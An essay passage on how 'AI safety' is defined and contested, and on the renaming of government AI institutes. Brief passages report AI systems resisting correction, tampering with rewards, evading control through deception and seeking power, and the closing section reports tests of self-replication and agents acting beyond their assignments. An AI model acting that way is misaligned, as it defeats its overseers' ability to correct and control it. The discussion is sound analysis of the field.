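Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best. They say a good concept should explain why the research programmes everyone recognises as AI safety belong together, and should help reduce harm from AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a definition limited to future catastrophes fails the first test because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers study adversarial robustness, a system's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Both are useful against small harms as well as large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because it learned from text containing both.

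A definition based on safety engineering leaves out different work. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and look for ways to reduce the total risk. Nick Bostrom didn't use these methods to argue that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources, and philosophers don't use them when they ask whose values an AI system should follow. The definition would also exclude Yonadav Shavit's proposal for inspecting chips, though all three kinds of work are standard examples of AI safety research.

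A defender of the catastrophic definition can reply that research on today's models counts because it may help prevent a catastrophe later. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this assumes lessons from present models will carry over to future ones. Two teams could run the same experiments, and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety. In practice, those would be the researchers who already believed in the catastrophic definition. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also define the field by its aims, so under their definition too, the same experiments could count or not, depending on whether the researchers meant to prevent harm. The problem is smaller for them, since almost anyone who tests a model's defences can claim to be preventing some harm.

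For the second test, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and sends experts to advise governments on the same basis. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community should prevent the most harm, because it can choose any project open to the other two and many more.

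This conclusion follows almost entirely from how the paper describes the first community. A field that accepts every kind of harm might still fund whatever is fashionable, or divide money equally among its members. A definition determines which projects are eligible, but people still have to rank them, and the paper gives little reason to expect that they would do it well. Specialisation also isn't always harmful. Medicine doesn't suffer because cardiologists don't treat cancer, since other doctors treat it.

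A narrow field causes harm if it takes money and political attention that other fields need. Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe this is happening, and their second argument depends on it. Their first argument is better supported because anyone can check that the same methods work against different harms.

### Whom governments consult

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*, that technical research alone could not make AI safe. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The British government was then preparing for the Bletchley summit and, they noted, had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the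 trust and safety teams that dealt with existing harms. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, Lazar and Nelson wrote that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

Lazar and Nelson therefore argued for a wider range of methods as well as a longer list of harms, and a reader can accept one without the other. Someone who cares only about extinction still has reason to study institutions, because whether anyone switches off a dangerous system may depend on who is making money from it.

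Older technologies provide good evidence for the argument about methods. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger recall that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates as a result. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, were less accurate on dark skin, and during the COVID pandemic they routinely failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in some patients. Any safety engineer would count injury and death as harms, so narrow expertise failed even when safety was defined as preventing physical harm.

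The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, wanted the summit to adopt an "expansive definition of safety". Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, set out its position and sorted harms into four kinds:

- accidental harms, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination by a program that sifts job applications;
- misuse, such as generating misinformation;
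- supply chain harms, such as poor conditions for workers, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data in training;
- structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies.

Davies and Birtwistle argued that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international rules. They also thought that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, so a model far behind the most advanced ones can do unexpected harm in a new setting. The importance of setting is a good reason not to regulate by ability alone.

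Their comparison with other industries is weaker. They write that the idea of safety protects core values in medicine, air travel and food, and they include whether food will stay affordable as an example. But people usually call that food security, and governments tend to assign it to different officials from those who inspect kitchens for bacteria.

### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) counted papers to try to settle what AI safety researchers work on. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They then removed papers that were not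 mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied to only one narrow use. That left 383, all from before November 2023.

They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when a program misclassifies a picture because the image is corrupted or people mislabelled the training data. Many others dealt with the difficulty of monitoring what a system does. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and it included the few papers on extinction. About two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy, according to Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*.

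Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the work that made aircraft and power stations safer, and that existential risk should not define it. Their choice of search terms partly determined this result, because a term like "robust" can pick up work by a statistician who makes a classifier robust to mislabelled pictures and may never have thought of it as AI safety. The review also left out most preprints, much of what AI companies publish, and the alignment community's forums, such as LessWrong. They acknowledge these gaps and advise caution.

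The search would also miss a paper on discrimination or unemployment unless the paper used one of the three safety words. Privacy comes up in two of the eight types of risk, but no type is devoted to discrimination or jobs. The review is therefore good evidence that many engineers work on the reliability of AI without mentioning extinction, but it provides little evidence on whether research on bias or wages belongs to the same field.

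It also fits the engineering definition better than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer. Kasirzadeh wants people to see AI safety as the newest chapter in the history of systems safety. She answers the objection that present remedies won't work on superintelligence by comparing them with early aircraft inspections, which developed into strict rules as people learned from failures. The comparison works for any failure that enough people survive to investigate, but the alignment community worries most about one that people would not survive.

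### Was the term always broad?

Nelson told Albergotti that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow AI safety to technical questions about future systems. On her account, AI safety was broad from the start, and those who wanted a broad meaning were only restoring the original one.

Some uses of "safety" before 2023 support Nelson. OpenAI referred to safety in 2019 when it withheld GPT-2 over concerns about spam and fake news. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, with "Safe and Effective Systems" as the first principle. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads that principle as covering discrimination and bias. But the Blueprint deals with algorithmic discrimination and data privacy under two of its other four principles. Nelson also led the work on the Blueprint, so it is better evidence of her own usage than of anyone else's.

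David Krueger's recollections are better evidence for her case, because he belongs to the community that used the term narrowly. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that people used to distinguish "short-term safety" from "long-term safety" and counted AI ethics as part of the first. By 2020, some of his colleagues were also using the phrase "AI existential safety", which they would hardly have needed if "AI safety" had still clearly meant preventing extinction.

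Other uses of the term are evidence against her view. In 2015, CSER applied "AI safety" only to people who worked on superintelligence, and in 2018 Brundage and colleagues limited it to unintended harm. Weidinger and colleagues still called discrimination and misinformation "ethical and social risks" in 2021. In a 2022 guide to the field, the AI researcher Sam Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, though he admitted that "AI safety" was vague enough to mean other things.

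Nelson's own allies contradict her. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the catastrophic conception of AI safety is as old as the phrase itself. Davies and Birtwistle wrote in September 2023 that "AI safety" was "not an established term", which could hardly be true if the phrase had always had a settled broad meaning.

She is also only partly right about Britain. In its introduction to the 2023 summit, the UK Government stated that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and was best considered as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended almost the same definition. The government narrowed the programme instead, concentrating the summit on the most advanced models. The American position was broader in both respects. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech during the summit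 about "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

Researchers were studying unfair and unreliable algorithms long before 2023, and a few people already called that work "safety", but the narrow use of the term is at least as old. This history need not undermine the case for a wide definition, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini are arguing about what the term should mean.

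### Whether safety then covers every value

The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley used "safety" broadly. John Tasioulas, who directs the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected that it stretched the word beyond catastrophe and threats to "life and limb" to cover nearly everything people value (University of Oxford, 2023). Fearnley and Habli make a related complaint, describing the word's spread as concept creep.

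Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that their definition leaves out benefits, explanations that people deserve for their own sake, and justice for past victims. But this reply depends on what counts as a harm, which their definition leaves open. They count the private concentration of power as part of AI safety but exclude most questions about power and legitimacy. Anyone can bring in another value by describing its loss as a harm, as Lazar and Nelson do with democracy.

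Defining safety so broadly makes it harder to describe conflicts between safety and other values. Vallor and Luger, who wanted a broader approach to safety, also asked whether people would trade justice or civil liberty for it, and quoted Rousseau's remark that one can live tranquilly in a dungeon. Their question makes sense only if safety is one value among several. If safety already includes liberty, a critic can no longer complain that a government has sacrificed liberty for safety.

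### Whether it can guide priorities

Albergotti objects that no agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI. He asks readers to imagine that America's workplace safety regulator also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. A related worry is that research on catastrophes would lose priority in a field that included everything else.

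Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such research would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, a community that judges projects on their merits will still fund it first. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, but they give no argument for this.

It is hard to judge projects on their merits when the estimates are this uncertain. Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 lives, and another would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. If the reduction were one in a hundred million, it would save only 80. Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, so nobody can say which project should come first.

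Other broad fields also have to set priorities among very different problems. Medicine includes both colds and cancer, and doctors manage to decide whom to treat first, partly because they have agreed ways of comparing illnesses. AI researchers have nothing similar for comparing a biased hiring program with a small chance of extinction. A narrower definition of AI safety would spare them that comparison, but a government with a limited budget would still have to make it.

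Davies and Birtwistle suggest that the choice is often unnecessary, because testing before release and holding companies to account would reduce many harms at once. This is plausible for accidents and misuse, but less so for the supply chain harms they include, since no test of a finished model can show how little a company paid the people who labelled its data.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* applies the safety engineers' standard of "unacceptable" risk to AI. That standard would also help because it sets a threshold below which engineers can stop reducing a risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has no threshold. Advocates of the wide view could add one, but people would then have to agree on how much discrimination or unemployment is acceptable.

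### Scholars who resist the label

Some of the people the wide definition would include do not want to be included. In July 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of companies' claims about language models, objected to journalists who described a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. The word implies that the two groups were once one, which Bender denied. In the opening of her post, which OODA Loop republished, she calls this framing "ahistorical" and contrasts people who research actual harms with people whose fears come from "fantasies" of all-powerful machines. Her account of the past is hard to reconcile with Nelson's, although both want more attention paid to the harms AI already causes.

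Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include research on bias whatever the researcher preferred to call it. But they also want safety and ethics researchers to publish at the same conferences and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which would require the researchers and companies to cooperate. Lazar helped to organise a workshop in November 2023 that brought the two groups of researchers together, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* still found them working in relative isolation.

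Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, gives a political reason for activists not to adopt "safety" as their goal. He fears that they would then be able to ask only for audits and reports, and would lose the chance to challenge surveillance or the decline of workers' power. He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account of President Truman's administration, which promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In her account, the promise implied that lawful violence was acceptable, and reformers who had wanted to stop the violence ended up modernising the police.

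An advocate of the wide definition can point out that Davies and Birtwistle explicitly list structural harms, so the word "safety" doesn't in itself limit anyone to audits. But the boundaries Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw lend some support to Chen, who is afraid of losing questions of power and legitimacy. They leave those questions largely to other fields, and write that AI safety research mostly takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it.

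Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have since taken a more modest approach. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. They treated these as separate fields and used "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for both. Ethics researchers had mostly studied injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers had mostly tried to anticipate the risks of new AI abilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with these shared problems, which researchers could work on together without first agreeing on a common name.

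## The case for a separate name for extinction risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants separate names for problems that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would put in one field. He told Albergotti in 2024 that "having AIs not kill everyone" is one project and getting banks to make fair loans with AI is another, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also suspected that AI bias researchers had broadened the term "AI safety" on purpose, but his argument for separate names doesn't depend on that suspicion.

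Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, gave Albergotti the more general advice to name the specific concern. Someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and someone worried about powerful models that anyone can download should talk about those. This rule gives extinction no special status, so a researcher who studies unfair lending could follow it without conceding that unfair lending matters less than extinction.

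### What "safe" means when everyone could die

In a 2022 forum post, *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Nate Soares of MIRI followed Yudkowsky in calling an artificial general intelligence safe if there was at least a 50% chance that using it would not kill over a billion people. No aircraft engineer would accept such odds, but Soares chose this standard because he expected people to fail to meet even that. He thought that AI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nearly all the difficulty lay in bringing the risk down from near-certainty. He argued that anyone who got it down to 50% would probably understand the system well enough to reduce the risk much further.

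Soares's standard is demanding because the system must also be powerful. An AI too weak to hurt anyone is easy to build, so he was interested only in systems capable enough to end the period in which someone else could build a lethal one.

The gap between these two meanings of "safe" is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. A regulator could reasonably call a lending program unsafe because it wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, while Soares would call a system safe even if it might well kill a billion people. One reader objected in the comments that safety is a continuing process of preventing bad outcomes rather than a property of a single system. The two problems look more alike if that is right, because banks and AI laboratories would both have to keep monitoring what they built.

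Soares disliked "safety" as a name for his own subject because he thought it encouraged people to settle for a harmless, useless machine, or to refuse every risk whatever the benefits. He preferred "alignment", though he saw that word "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and thought he might soon need another.

### How "alignment" broadened

Stuart Russell wrote about "value alignment" in November 2014, and people at MIRI soon shortened the phrase. By July 2018 the community had an Alignment Forum for its technical research. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, David Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk and was more specific. About five years later the two terms had switched roles, and a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", as he recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part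 one*.

Krueger blames the success of language models for reducing "alignment" to little more than getting a model to do what people want. The older problem was getting a model to *want* to do it, which is harder to check because developers cannot simply read a model's goals after training. Krueger calls the problem of checking whether training has worked the "assurance problem". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he complains that when companies call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems aligned to them. He lists several such confusions and says they all make the situation look better than it is.

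Imprecise names can mislead policymakers, which is a stronger reason for precise ones than the complaint that other topics have taken over the term. If a speaker tells a minister that alignment is going well, meaning that a chatbot follows instructions, the minister may wrongly conclude that the danger of losing control of AI is receding.

Paul Christiano, whose 2017 work helped introduce training on human feedback, disputes that anyone corrupted the word "alignment". In the forum discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he replies that the word never meant only preventing extinction. Russell meant matching a machine's goals to the values of the human race. An early MIRI paper called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky himself used the term for all the research needed to make advanced AI produce "good outcomes in the real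 world". Christiano calls this a terrible definition because almost any work might count, including work on fair loans if they turned out to matter enough.

The person he was answering conceded that the word had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that people on LessWrong had mostly used it that way. Both seem to be right. The published definitions were broad from the start, and a small group of readers read their own concern about extinction into them. Thousands of engineers who did not share that concern then began using the word, and they had no reason to interpret it that way. A replacement would therefore have to name the danger explicitly.

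### "AI existential safety"

Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, and Krueger tried this in June 2020 with *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They focused on extinction because it was more concrete than global catastrophe in general and nearly everyone would agree it was bad.

Critch explained the new term in a podcast recorded that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Colleagues who cared about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. They would therefore say things like "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which baffled people who saw a car crash as the obvious example of a safety problem. He suggested rereading "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. The paper still makes perfect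 sense read that way, so sceptics could easily accept it, but an interest in the paper did not show what a reader was worried about.

The new term's meaning began to widen within months. In November 2020 Critch defined AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". He acknowledged that this was a little more general than the definition he and Krueger had used in June. The broader definition was closer to the usage of Nick Bostrom, who never limited existential risk to extinction.

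In the same post, Critch predicted that the meaning of "alignment" was unlikely to drift if people used it to mean getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. That meaning has lasted, and it is close to the one Krueger now complains about.

Some writers adopted "existential safety". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) took up the distinction within months. A book chapter, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, is subtitled "A History of AI Existential Safety" and applies the phrase to research from the 2000s, when nobody was using it. But "existential safety" remained a specialist term. When Krueger joined the British AI Safety Institute as a research director, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher, not an AI existential safety researcher.

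### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

The next name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", was partly a joke. A Wiktionary entry reproduced in legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism* credits Yudkowsky with coining it in 2023, and in March of that year MIRI (2023) used it interchangeably with "alignment" in a post. Christiano had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints about changing meanings, but he liked the term as a name for the specific danger that an AI system deliberately kills everyone.

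The word would be hard to stretch to cover bank loans, but it would also be hard to use in a statute or the name of a government office. It is too narrow for some people who might want to use it. Someone who expects a misaligned AI to leave survivors cannot honestly say that it would kill everyone, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing their influence without necessarily dying. Wiktionary defines the word more loosely than its literal meaning, starting with "AI safety" and going on to mention preventing "harms such as literal human extinction".

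Another label, "hx-risk", may be emerging. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) lists it as a keyword alongside "x-risk", apparently to single out human extinction. The article warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. Someone who would welcome such a cosmos might not consider human extinction an existential catastrophe, so even the word "existential" can hide a disagreement about what people are trying to prevent.

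"Alignment" spread and lost its connection with extinction, while "existential safety" and "notkilleveryoneism" mostly kept theirs and did not spread. These are only a few cases, but a plausible explanation is that a word becomes common when people with other concerns find it useful and apply it to those concerns. Advocates of a separate name may have to choose between a precise name and a popular one.

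### The argument from dilution

Yudkowsky and Aguirre made their case to Albergotti in a few sentences. Spelled out, the worry that a broad name dilutes work on extinction has three premises:

1. Preventing extinction differs from preventing harms such as unfair lending in its causes, methods and stakes.
2. Projects that share a name come to share budgets and staff.
3. When they do, work on extinction loses out, although it addresses the largest risk.

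The difference in stakes is the easiest part of the case to defend, and a calculation in Critch's November post shows why. Suppose people carry out some operation with advanced AI a million times, and each time there is an independent probability *p* that it does not cause extinction. The chance of surviving all of them is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so even a 55% chance of survival requires *p* to be about 0.9999994. A bank whose lending program was equally reliable would expect to make fewer than one wrong decision in a million, and it could apologise and compensate the customer for that one, but nobody could correct an extinction.

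The causes differ less than Yudkowsky's contrast suggests. A lending program may be unfair because it learned from unfair past decisions, which doesn't require it to resist correction or seek power. But it may also be unfair because its designers rewarded it for predicting repayment but not for being fair. The alignment community fears the same kind of omission in far more capable systems.

The methods overlap even more, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue. Critch scored ten areas of research by how much he thought new contributions would help existential safety. He called the scores "entirely subjective", but he had good reason to notice where the two subjects differ.

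| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 |
| Learning what a person prefers | 1 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Combining many people's preferences into one decision | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 |
| Accountability | 8 |

One of the two people who proposed a separate name thought that research on fairness did more to prevent extinction than research on robustness or side effects, both standard topics in AI safety. His reason was largely political. Companies can resist a rule by claiming that nobody knows how to comply with it, and they lose that excuse once researchers show how to make a system fair. He thought this would make it easier to pass later rules meant to prevent extinction. He also thought a catastrophe was likely to involve many companies and AI systems interacting over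 years, which he considered more like the problems ethics usually deals with than like a car crash.

This undermines the claim that the work must be separate, but the names still aren't interchangeable. *ARCHES* warns that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security. Researchers who share a method still need to specify which danger they have tested it against.

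There is less evidence that a shared name leads to a shared budget. According to Albergotti, the American AI Safety Institute's remit ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, so some of these subjects did share an office. But a government that wanted a single office for AI would probably have given it much the same list under any title. Public health covers restaurant hygiene, smoking and pandemics, and governments can still give each its own staff and money. Changing the name would not end the competition for money either, because a finance ministry could still weigh "existential safety" against "AI ethics" when setting its AI budget.

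The third premise is plausible for any rare disaster. In 2020 many countries discovered that their preparations for a pandemic had lost out to more immediate demands, even though everybody agreed that pandemics belonged to public health. This supports the worry about neglect, but it also suggests that the cause is how rarely such disasters happen. Work on extinction risk would face the same difficulty under a separate name, and might have fewer allies when budgets were cut.

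### What a separate name could cost

Critch himself warned researchers not to quarrel over the distinction between extinction risk and other harms. In the 2020 podcast, he said that someone who gets angry at colleagues for discussing unfair loans instead of extinction slows down a change that both need. For decades, computer scientists had won grants by describing only the benefits of their work. Researchers on bias were helping to make it normal to discuss harm, which he thought would make it easier to discuss extinction too.

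A movement concerned mainly with extinction can also remain small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. The article argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants. But the marchers already belonged to what Transformer calls the AI safety movement, so the broad name had not won them wide support, and their slogans probably kept more people away than the name did.

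The term's history is a better reason to keep it. Critch called it a "huge accomplishment" that talking about safety had become normal among AI researchers around 2015 and 2016. He guessed that by 2020 at least 30% of those at a major machine-learning conference would acknowledge that AI might cause human extinction, compared with almost none six years earlier. This was a rough impression, and he included people who merely thought that anything could happen. Rapid progress in AI must also have changed some minds, but the wider label gave researchers a respectable way to raise the subject and later led to a senior post for Krueger in a government institute.

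In September 2026 concern about extinction reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were racing to create technology that could destroy the human race. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the blogger Noah Smith called it the week that "AI safety hit the big time" and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Krueger thinks that "AI safety", a term the community spent a decade trying to replace, has come "full circle" and is again shorthand for preventing extinction, although it also covers much else.

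Some people are unhappy with that recovery. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), a critic of the community, agrees that the term has gone mainstream but tells readers that it does not mean what they think. Yudkowsky could make the same complaint from the opposite position, since a newcomer cannot tell from the words "AI safety" that anyone is talking about human extinction. Coxon avoided the problem without a new name by saying outright what he was afraid of, as Aguirre had recommended.

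## The case for replacing safety with security

Governments also grew unhappy with the term. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of institutes they had founded less than two years earlier, and Britain replaced it with "security". Supporters of this change want public bodies to concentrate on crime, attacks and threats to the nation, and to leave discrimination and offensive content to others.

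### The official meaning in 2023

People who wanted to replace safety with security were reacting to a few days in the autumn of 2023, when governments gave AI safety its widest official meaning. For the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, British officials wrote a discussion paper that sorted the risks of the most advanced AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms were degraded information, labour market disruption and bias. Misuse covered using AI to help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Loss of control could happen in two ways. AI systems might try to gain influence, or people might hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer take them back, which is close to what *Gradual Disempowerment* later described.

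The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind, on the second day of the summit. The institute grew out of the £100 million taskforce on advanced models. Its founding document set four priorities for testing: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. The effects on society it listed were manipulation, psychological harm, invasions of privacy, damage to democratic institutions, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

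President Biden had signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covered risks such as AI helping non-experts make weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It also dealt with workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, tags the order with nine kinds of risk.

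The order was broad, but its drafters did not call everything in it safety. "Safe and secure" AI was the first of eight principles, and workers, civil rights and privacy came under others. Vice President Kamala Harris went further in a speech in London two days later. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? She also announced an American AI Safety Institute. Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the American approach set out in the speech covered problems ranging from young people's mental health to fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

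### Arguments for a narrower mandate

Albergotti compared mandates like these to asking a workplace safety regulator to also fight discrimination and retrain the unemployed. He thinks AI is so far a collection of tools for automation, and that automation has always affected every part of society. An agency responsible for all its effects would be responsible for almost everything. He doubts that the people who keep criminals from making biological weapons should also check whether an image generator reflects ethnic diversity.

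His comparison supports a narrow mandate, but one that covers more than attackers. A workplace regulator deals mostly with accidents that nobody need intend, such as a press crushing a worker's hand. If AI safety followed that model, it would keep physical harm and drop discrimination, and a badly designed system that killed people would be a central concern. A body that dealt only with crime and hostile states would have to leave that system to others.

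Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, told Albergotti more bluntly that there was obviously a difference between protecting civilisation from destruction and making sure that enough women in headscarves appear when somebody asks for a picture of a car mechanic. He called the confusion "purposeful" and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The difference is real, but Solana gave no evidence that anyone had confused the two on purpose.

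A more practical worry came up at a March 2024 meeting of the committee that advised the White House on AI. One attendee told Albergotti that a broad definition combines an inherently political issue, content moderation, with a nonpolitical one, biological weapons. Conservatives might then see all of AI safety as "woke AI", and work that nearly everyone supports would suffer by association with work that half the country dislikes. Nelson replied that many of the broader concerns, including teenagers' mental health and fraud against the elderly, had support in both parties.

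Much of what the attendee feared later happened. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and he mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as Black. In July Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which also cited Gemini's historical pictures. In his AI Action Plan, released the same day, he told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from government guidance on managing AI risks.

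It is hard to know how much of this a narrower term would have prevented. Vance objected at least as strongly to regulation, which he thought could kill a growing industry. He would presumably have objected to binding rules on biological risk too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the administration's early policy as a race, mainly against China, that Trump's officials thought America would win by leaving companies alone. But testing for biological and cyber risks survived the change of government, as the attendee might have hoped.

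Another argument is that governments are better placed than companies to do some security work. A company can hire people to find biased answers in its chatbot, but it cannot easily find out whether the chatbot has worked out a classified weapon design, because the company isn't allowed to know the design. Police and intelligence agencies also know more than any laboratory about who is trying to misuse AI. This is a sound reason for a government testing body to start with security, but a weaker reason for it to work only on security, because governments also do safety work, such as investigating air crashes and inspecting reactors.

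### New names for the institutes

The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. This was three days after Vance's speech, and Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the Paris summit's final declaration. According to the announcement, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

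Within days, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed out that every harm on that list has a clear perpetrator. The centre, an American advocacy group, added that English is unusual in separating "safety" from "security", and that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. The same Chinese word could therefore translate "safety" in the institute's old name and "security" in its new one.

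On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards and its agreements with companies were voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit anyone. The centre kept the job of testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks. Its new tasks included looking for backdoors and "covert malicious behavior" in foreign systems, and resisting foreign rules that Lutnick's department considered burdensome.

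"Security" can also expand to cover new subjects, and work on foreign systems soon brought political content back in. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. One can defend this as a security matter, because a hostile government may use a chatbot for propaganda. But it required government staff to judge whether a chatbot's political statements were misleading, and critics of content moderation had wanted to keep that kind of judgement away from work on weapons.

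In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had agreed to form at a summit in Seoul the year before, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute coordinates it. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", which may have made it easier for members to agree on. Several members, including Japan, Canada and South Korea, still had institutes with "safety" in their names, and Australia had announced a new one only weeks earlier. Britain's institute was the only one whose English name had replaced "safety" with "security".

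### Whether the British institute's work changed

Kyle said when he announced the new name that the institute's work "won't change". Its published research since then allows a rough check.

| Subject in the 2023 remit | In the February 2025 announcement | Work since the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | The main focus | Simulated cyberattacks; tests of safeguards against biological misuse |
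| Loss of control | Not among the examples | Alignment grants; tests of self-replication and of agents' unsanctioned actions |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Not among the examples | Studies of political persuasion and of emotional reliance on chatbots |
| Bias and discrimination | Explicitly not a focus | No longer a priority |

Loss of control is the most surprising row, because it can happen without a criminal or a hostile state. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners that included Canada's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. That December it reported that two leading models had succeeded more than 60% of the time in tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without permission. In its July 2026 tests, agents took unsanctioned actions online, and in its later simulation with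 Astra, the model attacked targets outside its assignment.

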